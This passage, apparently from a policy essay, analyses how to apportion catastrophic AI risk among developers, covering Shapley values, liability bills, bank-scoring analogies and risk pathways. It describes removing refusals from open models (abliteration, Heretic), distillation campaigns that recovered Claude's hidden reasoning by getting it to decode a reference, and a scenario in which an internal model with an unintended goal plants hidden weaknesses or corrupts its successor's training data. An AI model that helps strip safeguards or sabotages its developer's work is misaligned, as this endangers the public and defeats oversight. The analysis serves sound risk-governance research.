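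These shares depend heavily on how rare adapters are. If any of m adapters could work with any of n models, the releasers together get m/(m + n) of the risk. With ten adapters and two models, the releasers get 5 of the 6 points, or 2.5 each instead of 1. Removing refusals is simple enough that a tool like Heretic can let thousands of people do it, which moves most of that risk to the releasers. When an attack needs months of specialist training, fewer people can adapt a model for it, so much more of the risk stays with the adapter.

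In a levy on developers alone, the adapter would be part of the background and each releaser would get 3 points. As the number of adapters grows, each releaser's Shapley value also approaches 3 points.

### Tests of altered models

To find out how much risk a release adds, a developer has to test modified versions that other people could make, because the published model may refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, before releasing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

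OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without making the model less capable. They then trained it to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser, and separately to solve hacking puzzles. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's biology tests. On tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

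OpenAI concluded that releasing the gpt-oss weights might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, and this contributed to its decision to release them. It hadn't given the competing open models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. METR (2025) reviewed the method but didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

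OpenAI also tried to limit the danger in advance by cutting some of the biology data in the model's training by about half, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. This is consistent with the better results from filtering, since about half of that data remained.

The third rule would assign gpt-oss very little of the risk from altered open models, but its Shapley value would be higher. If gpt-oss and the three open models that Wallace and colleagues compared it with were interchangeable, each releaser would get 5% of the risk with one adapter and nearly 25% with very many adapters. These figures also apply only to methods known in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

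Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar study from July 2026. The company trained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. This test was weaker than OpenAI's because the company describes training the models to comply, but not training them to become as capable as possible in dangerous fields. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and none found that it would meaningfully increase the risk.

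Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced the same month, did advance what open-weight models can do. When British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, and that its safeguards didn't block the testers' requests.

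Moonshot took more care with the next version. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, which may be because the simulations don't depend much on the skill Moonshot reduced. People with the weights can also try to train that skill back.

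Cost also matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that each attempt at one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the Claude models, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Claude attempt.

### Duties that depend on the closed frontier

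Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and published in November 2026, bases a developer's duties on how its open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance.

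This is a sensible way to spend limited testing effort, but the best closed models are a lenient baseline. Most open models trail them by some months, so few would face the strictest duties. Closed models also have filters and monitoring. For an attacker who can't get past these, the best available model is the best open one already released, and a new open model can far exceed it while still trailing the best closed models.

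Tse and colleagues partly deal with this by asking developers to assess models with their safeguards removed, and to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.ai makes one of the best models behind the frontier, so it has a commercial interest in lighter duties for such models. But it released GLM-5.3 in stages, letting vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights.

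### Copying a model through its answers

Companies often use distillation legitimately, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. LawAI quotes a White House official who called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about companies that covertly copy a competitor's model on a huge scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five of them.

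| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that the campaigns listed from May to July ran for all three months. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with every company in the table. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has drawn attention to such attacks since early 2025, and that Google published a tracker of them in 2026.

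The developers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, because this teaches another model how to solve a problem. Anthropic hides the full text and returns a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered the full reasoning by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to decode it. Both companies also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers.

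The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability the developers gained. Z.ai copied Claude's reasoning but also used Claude to clean up transcripts and grade other models' answers, and many of the Moonshot exchanges came from ordinary customers. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The research also found that copying general reasoning could help a model reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

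Others think the copied models depend less on Claude than this suggests. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers have less need of Claude or GPT. This also makes it harder to tell which model was distilled from which. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that ending distillation would be only a temporary setback, and mostly for independent developers, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking, which would mean that copying passes on some abilities better than others.

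### What an unwilling source owes

Suppose one developer distills another's model, and the resulting model poses 6 points of risk. If the copying developer would otherwise have built a 5-point model, distillation added 1 point. The Shapley value splits that point equally between the two developers, so the source model's developer gets half a point, or 8% of the total. If the copying developer could otherwise have built only a 2-point model, distillation added 4 points, and the source model's developer gets 2, or 33%. The dispute about how much distillation helps therefore changes that developer's share fourfold in this example.

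The Shapley value doesn't depend on whether a developer consented to sharing an ability, because none of its four axioms involves consent. That is right for estimating how a company's existence changes the total risk. An ability that leaks is just as dangerous as one its developer gives away, and possibly more so, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

For a levy or liability, the fairest rule is probably to charge a developer whose model is covertly distilled only for the risk that reasonable protection would have prevented. Charging it for everything the distiller does seems unfair, because the developer is the victim of fraud. But a developer's residual risk includes the chance that someone steals its weights, and covert distillation is a slower and less complete form of the same theft. Under this rule, a company that sells an unprotected model to anonymous accounts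 would owe more than one whose defences a determined competitor eventually broke.

Protecting a model does seem to deter distillation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use.

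Z.ai's switch also shows the limits of one company's defences. If either of two models is good enough to copy, protecting only one may leave the total risk unchanged, as in the case of two open models and one adapter.

Even good defences against distillation let some attempts through. One developer sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger attack. Companies can show users a summary in place of the full reasoning, but in *The Distillation Game* (2026), models trained on summaries from commercial systems still gained some ability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that simple attacks on the available outputs can work as well as stealing the full reasoning if the copier trains its model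 further afterwards.

Distillation can also spread a model's abilities through open weights. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train several versions of its Qwen models. Qwen accounts for roughly 30% of the stripped models and copies that 10a Labs found, nearly all of which predate Alibaba's campaign. If Alibaba releases the weights of the newer versions, some of Claude's abilities could reach people who have never had an Anthropic account. The risk would then have to be divided among Anthropic, Alibaba and whoever removed the refusals.

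### Methods that anyone can read

A published method can spread further than any single model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which other developers then built on. It argues that the developers with the most compute tend to make the most notable discoveries. If so, a measure based only on each developer's own models will understate the largest developers' share of risk.

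Someone else would presumably have found a design comparable to Google's transformer eventually, so it would be unreasonable to attribute every harm from a transformer to Google. Google's contribution is the extra risk from having the design sooner, minus any benefit from having more time to study it, and nobody knows how many years sooner it arrived.

Keeping a method secret may not delay competitors for long either. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Knowing that the approach worked was apparently enough for a capable competitor, though less capable ones may have needed DeepSeek's description of its method.

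There is better evidence about the spread of abliteration, a technique that came from safety research. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in language models depend largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. More than a year later, Heretic turned this kind of finding into a one-command tool, which spread far faster than the paper had. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new models with refusals removed.

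Easier stripping didn't clearly increase the use of stripped models. The number of new programs that used them started rising quickly in mid-2025, when Ollama made them easy to install, months before Heretic came out. Before anyone had described abliteration, people could already strip models by retraining them. The paper therefore added to the supply of stripped models, but it would be hard to show that it added much to the harm.

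The same research also had safety benefits. Thinking Machines credits work on open weights, including this paper, with revealing how shallow refusal training is. Without it, developers might have kept treating refusals as a reliable safeguard for open models. OpenAI also had to decide how much to disclose when it published its study of gpt-oss. It described its harmful training only in outline and kept the altered weights private.

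Suppose five developers each pose 2 points of risk, and a paper halves the risk at each of them but also helps two more developers build models that pose 1 point each. The total falls from 10 points to 7, so the publisher deserves credit for removing 3 points. If the paper helps eight new developers instead of two, the total rises to 13. A safety method that is useless for building more capable models would not add developers, so the case for publishing it is much stronger.

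### A bill that makes the releaser pay

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill from July that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless or that its model was defective. The bill covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Unlike California's law, it adds up harm over any 12-month period, so many separate small incidents could qualify together.

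A company that releases weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or its derivatives. All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could recover all their damages from any one of them. That company could then recover part of the money from the others, according to each one's "proximate causal contribution". The institute's summary gives no formula for these shares. The Shapley value could provide one, but someone would first have to estimate what would have happened without each company.

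Suppose the adapter in the earlier example used the first company's model. The bill covers only frontier developers and exempts end users and most downstream businesses, so the first company would pay the victims in full, although its Shapley value was 1 point of the 6. The second company would pay nothing because its model, though equally suitable, was not used in the attack. Charging the second company nothing makes sense when dividing damages after a disaster, but a levy collected in advance should charge both companies. The victims might still be able to sue the adapter under existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

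The open-weight clause doesn't apply to a company whose closed model somebody else distilled, because that company didn't release the weights. The company might still count as part of the chain of development, and joint liability could then make it pay for all the harm caused by a copy it had tried to prevent.

European rules place more responsibility on whoever adapts a model. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties. This can be enforced against an established business but not against an anonymous account on a file-sharing site.

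The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B took less than half of that, so the bill would not have covered its release or the release of the small models whose safeguards people remove most often. If a developer published the weights of a model above the threshold in January 2027, liability for new harm would end in January 2032, but anyone with a copy could still run the model.

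## How far the measures disagree, and what a combined formula does

Suppose the AI industry consists of three developers. A usually reaches new capabilities first, B runs the most popular chatbot, and C is the only one that publishes its models' weights. The table gives their shares under four of the measures, followed by two averages. "Freely modifiable access" means use of models that people can download and alter. All the figures are invented.

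| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Users | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| First arrivals at new capabilities | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Freely modifiable access | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all four | 35% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Average of compute and users | 35% | 52.5% | 12.5% |

With equal weights on all four measures, each of the three developers gets about a third of the risk. But C's 32.5% is an average of figures that range from 5% to 100%. Someone who thinks the danger comes from whoever reaches a new ability first would give C 5%, and someone who worries only about people removing safeguards would give it 100%, so neither would agree with the average.

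The row for freely modifiable access supplies 25 of the 32.5 points in C's average. Leaving it out cuts C's share to 10%, while leaving out compute raises it only to about 38%. A gets 35% under both averages by coincidence. Without the access row, A's share would be about 47%.

Combining measures is still reasonable, because each one leaves something out. Compute doesn't reflect C's decision to publish its weights, and user counts leave out the models a company keeps to itself. Using several inputs also limits the effect of one bad estimate. If an outsider overstates A's share of compute by 12 points, A's average over the four measures rises by only 3. But this protection depends on the errors being unrelated. If none of the inputs reflects safeguards, adding another measure of size won't help.

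### Friedman's riskiness formula

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies should pay the rest, each in proportion to its "riskiness".

He suggests approximating riskiness with a formula that uses inputs like compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products. A shorter article, Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue. Neither article gives weights for the inputs or tests the formula on real companies.

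The last row of the table gives compute and revenue equal weight, using the number of users as a stand-in for revenue. Under this formula, C, whose models anyone can alter, would pay the least, and A and B together would have seven eighths of the combined share.

Friedman's three inputs, compute, parameters and revenue, all measure the size of a company or its models. He expects safer companies to owe less, which is supposed to give companies a reason to take care. But a company that halved the failure rate of its filters would owe the same as before, because none of the three inputs would change. He offers the inputs only as examples, and a finished formula could include safeguards, though these are among the hardest things to quantify.

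### How the FDIC scores a bank

Friedman models the formula on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US agency that repays depositors when a bank fails and charges banks for the insurance. The FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011) explains how the agency scores large banks, generally those with at least $10 billion in assets, and works through the calculation for an imaginary Bank A.

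The FDIC first converts each measure into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest risk. For example, a bank whose core earnings are 2% of its assets or more scores 0 for earnings, and one that earns nothing scores 100. Bank A earns 0.67%, so it scores 66.5. Most of the cutoffs for 0 and 100 are the 10th and 90th percentiles for large banks between 2000 and 2009.

Government examiners also rate each bank on matters such as its capital and management, and a lower rating is better. *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327*, part of the federal banking regulations, gives the formula for turning a weighted average rating r between 1 and 3.5 into a score:

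score = 25 + (20/3) × (r² − 1)

Bank A's rating of 2.2 becomes 50.6. The FDIC then takes a weighted average of three components.

| Component | Bank A's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners' ratings | 50.60 | 30% | 15.18 |
| Ability to withstand trouble with its assets | 91.90 | 50% | 45.95 |
| Ability to withstand trouble with its funding | 48.96 | 20% | 9.79 |
| Total | | | 70.92 |

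The FDIC then multiplies the total by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which depends on how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. Bank A's final score could be from about 57 to 85. This score determines the bank's rate. Under the 2011 schedule, large banks' initial rates ran from 5 to 35 cents a year for every $100 of assets minus capital. The bill therefore depends on how likely the bank is to get into trouble, how much its failure would cost and how big it is.

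Some evidence supports the weights. FDIC analysts ranked large banks by risk at the end of 2009, giving the worst ranking to those that had failed or received significant government support. The agency then checked how well data from 2005 to 2008 predicted the ranking and based the weights largely on the results. Murton and Jarvill (2011), in *Final Rule on the Deposit Insurance Assessment Base, Assessment Rate Adjustments*, told the FDIC's board that the new measures predicted banks' performance in 2009 significantly better than examiners' ratings alone or the older financial ratios.

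This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the FDIC judged its measures on the same ranking it had used to set the weights, and that ranking was partly its own analysts' opinion. But the FDIC at least had some failed banks to learn from, and it knew what the formula was supposed to estimate, because the law requires it to base a bank's charge on the probability that the bank will cause a loss and the likely size of that loss.

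### The Basel score

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, uses a formula much closer to the four-measure average. The committee uses it to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, so that they can be made to hold more capital. Its *Global systemically important banks* lists 13 indicators, such as the payments a bank handles and its claims on borrowers abroad. For each indicator, the formula divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies the result by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300 on that indicator.

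The Committee groups the indicators into five categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. It averages the scores within each category, with slightly different weights in the last one, and then averages the five categories equally. For example, a bank with 3% of the total for size, 2% for connections and 1% for each of the others would score 160. A score above 130 puts a bank on the list, and capital requirements rise with each further 100 points. Unlike a Shapley value, the score can be calculated without estimating what would happen in hypothetical banking systems.

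The Committee argues that using many indicators covers more of what makes a bank important, and is more robust than using a few indicators or the available models. But it gives no statistical evidence for weighting each category at 20%.

Equal weights also don't guarantee that each category has equal influence on the score. Hurlin and Pérignon pointed out in *Systemic Risk Score* that the categories in which banks' figures vary most dominate the result. In 2013 the Committee found that the category for hard-to-replace services was affecting some banks' scores more than intended, and capped it at 500 points. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon estimated in *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2016) that bias in the method reduced some banks' regulatory capital by more than €20 billion. In *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (2019), they used data on 119 banks and concluded that the method "severely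 distorts" how regulators allocate capital requirements among banks.

Freely modifiable access has the same effect on the three AI developers, because their figures differ most in that row. Capping the row at 50% would cut C's average from 32.5% to 20%, but the three shares would then add up to only 87.5%. Bank supervisors can accept a total below 100% because they use the Basel score only to sort banks into groups. A levy would require scaling the shares back up to 100%, which gives 40% for A, 37% for B and 23% for C. A cap might also be a mistake, because C's high figure is correct if most of the danger comes from downloadable models.

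The Basel score measures the damage a bank's failure would cause and deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. Friedman cites the FDIC, but a formula based on compute, parameters and revenue would be more like Basel's, because it would mostly measure size.

### Tests that only decide who is covered

AI laws also combine several criteria, but they use them to decide which developers or models to cover. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still poses a systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the European market and the number of registered end-users. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a high figure on one can make up for a low figure on another.

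California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds. A company with no frontier model is exempt, however high its revenue.

Neither test produces a share. If A, B and C all qualified, they would all be covered, whether C's share of the risk was 5% or 100%. SB 53 has little need for shares because, as Schwarcz and Wolff explain, it focuses on reporting rather than on making companies liable for harm.

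The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), uses one test to decide which developers it covers and another to divide the damages. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a compute threshold. After a catastrophe, the liable developers would divide the cost according to how far each one's contribution to the model's capabilities caused the harm, how far it contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm. Compute and revenue aren't among these factors. The bill sets no weights for these factors, so a court would have to decide how much each one counts.

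Coverage tests can also go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as on the model itself. Updating a threshold changes who has to comply, whereas each update to the weights in a levy would move money between competitors, so companies would probably fight over it.

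### Weights without outcomes

There are no past AI catastrophes to use for fitting a formula's weights or calibrating safety grades. Smaller incidents are only a partial substitute, because the company with the most of them may not be the one most likely to cause a catastrophe. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is therefore largely a matter of judgement.

Trout (2024) would rely on judgement more openly. He proposes a government insurance programme, mandatory for developers above a compute threshold, that would use surveys of experts to help set each developer's price. Experts can consider safeguards and how different factors interact. But companies would find the results harder to predict, and the experts might disagree as much as the four measures do.

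### Adding and multiplying

A very capable model with perfect safeguards poses no risk of misuse, however many people use it. But a formula that averaged capability, number of users and safeguard failures could still assign the model's developer a large share of the risk, because a zero for failures would lower the average without making it zero.

Suppose developer D's hazard is three times developer E's, but D's safeguards let through 1% of D's hazard and E's let through 49% of E's. D has 75% of the combined hazard and 2% of the summed failure rates, which average to 38.5%. But residual risk is the hazard multiplied by the fraction that gets through. That gives D 3 units of risk and E 49, so D's share is about 6%.

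The FDIC multiplies by the cost of a failure, but its factor ranges only from 0.8 to 1.2, so it can make one bank's score at most one and a half times another's. That would be much too narrow for AI safeguards, since one company's filters may let through ten times as many attempts as another's.

Multiplying the four rows of the first table would also be wrong. A and B have no freely modifiable access, so their products would be zero and C would get all of the risk. That would make sense only if every catastrophe required downloadable weights.

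A better formula would multiply the factors that each route to harm needs, then add the results. Suppose attackers can use either a developer's own service or weights they have downloaded. If the risk from the services is proportional to compute times users, A accounts for 29% of it, B for 67% and C for 4%. C accounts for all of the risk from downloaded weights. Each developer's overall share then depends on how much of the total risk comes from each route.

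| Fraction of the risk from downloaded weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 33.5% | 52% |

C's share still varies widely, but the disagreement is now about how attackers would get hold of a dangerous model, and people can look for evidence of that. By contrast, it's hard to know what evidence would show that compute deserves a weight of 25%.

The FDIC also avoids averaging when one high score might reveal a serious danger. It has two measures of how heavily a bank depends on particular kinds of loans, and counts only the worse score. Bank A scored 100 on one and 76 on the other, so the FDIC used 100. Some commenters asked it to average the two, but the agency refused because the measures cover different risks. Applying this rule to the AI developers gives 70 for developer A, 65 for B and 100 for C, or 30%, 28% and 43% of the total. The rule is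 a cautious way to decide which developers to examine closely, but it estimates shares poorly because it ignores everything except each developer's highest figure.

### Counting the same thing twice

Two of Friedman's inputs overlap, because a model's training compute depends partly on its parameter count. Suppose each developer's share of parameters equals its share of compute, and we again use its share of users as a proxy for its share of revenue. An equally weighted average of compute, parameters and revenue then gives A 38%, B 48% and C 13%. B's share is about four points lower than with compute and revenue alone, because the formula now counts the scale of training twice.

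Overlapping measures can still be useful, because the average of two unreliable estimates of the same thing may be more accurate than either. But it is a mistake to give each of them a full weight. The Basel Committee reduces this problem by averaging related indicators within a category before combining the categories. The FDIC dropped a proposed measure of banks' funding because its estimate of losses already took funding into account.

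Double counting is harder to fix when the inputs seem to measure different things. A popular chatbot brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which helps to train a better model and attract more users. A formula that includes all of these may penalize a large company several times for one advantage. Whether that's fair depends on whether each factor makes a catastrophe more likely in its own right.

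### What a rough formula can do for incentives

Defenders of a combined formula can reply that it doesn't have to be very accurate to change behaviour. Friedman wants companies to monitor one another, and a company that would owe 30% of the excess damages has almost as much reason to do so as one that would owe 35%. It may matter more that companies can predict the result. The FDIC gives banks an online calculator. The Basel Committee (2025) published the totals and individual banks' figures behind that year's scores, so a bank can work out how a change in its business would affect its score.

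This is a good reason to accept some error in the shares, but a useful formula still needs at least one input that falls when a company becomes safer, even if the measurement is rough. If the only inputs are compute and revenue, a company can reduce its payment by shrinking but not by improving its safeguards.

Using shares as inputs weakens the incentive further. C has 100% of freely modifiable access whether it publishes ten powerful models or one harmless one, so releasing less wouldn't lower its share unless it stopped publishing them. And if all developers halved their safeguard failures, none of their shares would change. Basel scores have this weakness because they compare banks with one another. The FDIC scores banks against fixed limits, so every bank can lower its rate by becoming safer. An AI levy could do the same by scoring each developer on a fixed scale and letting the total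 charge fall when the industry improves.

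## How the kind of catastrophe changes the shares

Much of the dispute over how to measure a developer's share of risk is about which pathways are likely, where a pathway is a specific course of events that leads from AI to a catastrophe. Someone who measures risk by downloads is usually picturing a terrorist with a laptop, while someone who measures it by which company reaches a new ability first is usually picturing an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

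### Weapons misuse

Someone who wants to kill a great many people chooses a model, gets it to help design a weapon, obtains materials and equipment, does the laboratory work and releases the weapon. They will look for the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job, and extra ability makes no difference.

Suppose developers A, B and C have models that score 95, 85 and 80 on a scale of biological skill. A and B run good filters, while anyone can download C's model and remove its refusals. If making a biological weapon takes a score of 70, attackers will use C's model, and C accounts for nearly all the risk. If it takes 90, only A's model is capable enough, and C accounts for none. Access to modifiable models is therefore the right measure for this pathway only if those models score above the threshold, which nobody knows.

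The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It notes that some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out the work. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common danger threshold from expected harm, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support a number.

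Some of the dangerous tools also come from outside the frontier companies. In one survey that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, 23% of the best specialised biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Dividing the whole pathway among A, B and C would leave out the people who made these tools.

### Cyberattacks

For each type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

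expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and then add up the types. Most attacks have several steps, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 70%, about 17% succeed, more than five times as many.

Cheap attempts can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a strong model has a 20% chance of breaking into a network and costs $100 per attempt, while a weak one has a 1% chance and costs $1. With $1,000, an attacker gets ten attempts with the strong model and an 89% chance that at least one works. The same money buys a thousand attempts with the weak model, and at least one is almost certain to work. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the weak model lacks some essential skill, every attempt will fail.

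*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by SaferAI, is one of the first systematic efforts to put numbers on such a calculation. It covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard test problems. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. They then drew thousands of random samples from the estimates to get a range for yearly losses.

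The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated losses for seven of the nine kinds of attack. To find out why, Murray and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each factor, using logarithms because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, harm rises eightfold, and a third of the increase is attributed to the number of attackers. No factor was the main cause across all nine kinds of attack, and attempts per attacker never contributed the most. So although attempts matter, a developer's share of attempts would be a poor measure of its share of the harm.

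The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The losses are also yearly averages in dollars, so a thousand small thefts can count as much as one disaster.

A more basic problem for dividing risk among developers is that the model assumes attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by altering an open model. This assumption is reasonable for estimating what AI adds to cybercrime, but it removes most of the differences between a careful developer and a careless one.

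Anterola and colleagues restore some of those differences with a multiplier for how a company releases its model. Public access through the company's own service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and downloadable weights can count as more. In their central example, a developer with a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. They chose the inputs as illustrations, so the 1.5% is a rough target for auditors to test.

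A developer that arrives first can also lower its share of this pathway by giving defenders a head start, like the five months that Project Glasswing gave them. If defenders fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month, 44% of the flaws are left for attackers after five months.

### Loss of control inside a company

Suppose a company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and check other models' work. Because the model has acquired a goal nobody intended, or because it makes a serious mistake on an important job, it leaves a hidden weakness in the company's software or corrupts the data that will train its successor. By the time anyone notices, the company may be relying on a more capable system with the same problem.

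According to the *International AI Safety Report*, such a scenario requires an AI system that is capable enough, tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and is deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that can edit training data has far more opportunity than a homework chatbot, so a chatbot with a billion users may add less risk than a single system used only inside a company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

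Customers still matter somewhat, though. In its February risk report, Anthropic examined eight ways one of its models might commit sabotage. Six would take place inside Anthropic, and the other two inside another large AI developer or a major government that used the model. Who the customers are therefore matters much more here than how many there are.

The ideal measure would combine how capable each company's best internal model is, what the model is permitted to do, and how closely people supervise it. Outsiders rarely know these things, so they can use the order in which companies reach new abilities as a rough substitute, though it doesn't measure supervision. The company that reaches a new ability first probably has the most capable internal model and can't learn from anyone else's accidents.

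### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research by itself can help build a better model, which then does the research faster. Suppose one developer has such a model six months before another, and automation makes its research four times as fast. In the six months before the follower has one too, the leader makes 24 months' worth of ordinary progress, which quadruples its lead.

On these numbers, the first developer to cross the threshold could account for almost all the risk afterward. If automation makes research only one and a half times as fast, the six-month lead grows to nine months' worth of progress, and the follower still has a meaningful share of the risk. The leader's advantage would also be smaller if its new methods leaked or if it ran short of computing power.

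Faster research isn't a catastrophe in itself, but Anthropic describes how it could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people stay in control of the AI systems, or lead to disaster if the systems have dangerous goals. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat it separately from misuse and base their proposed threshold on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. For the same reason, a calculation of shares should count automated research only through the pathways it makes more likely. A separate weight would count the same deaths twice.

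### Gradual loss of control through dependence

People could also lose control without any attack or escape. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they can no longer direct what happens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises one version of the argument, which is that ordinary people have power partly because economies, governments and cultures need their work, thinking and consent. If AI replaces these, then strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose their force.

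In this pathway, how widely a developer's models are used matters most, and users who couldn't manage without them count for more. A model with few users can't make a country dependent on it, however capable it is, but even a mediocre model might if it ran the country's payrolls, schools and ministries.

### Adding up the pathways

A developer's share of the total risk is

share = Σ (pathway's part of the total risk × developer's share of that pathway)

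where the sum covers every pathway. If the pathways' parts add up to 100%, and so do the developers' shares of each pathway, the final shares will too.

This example uses the same three invented developers. A usually reaches new abilities first, B has the most popular chatbot and C publishes its weights. For simplicity, misuse covers both weapons and cyberattacks, and automated research counts as part of loss of control. Priya thinks misuse makes up 50% of the total risk, loss of control 40% and dependence 10%. Jonas puts them at 10%, 70% and 20%.

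| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
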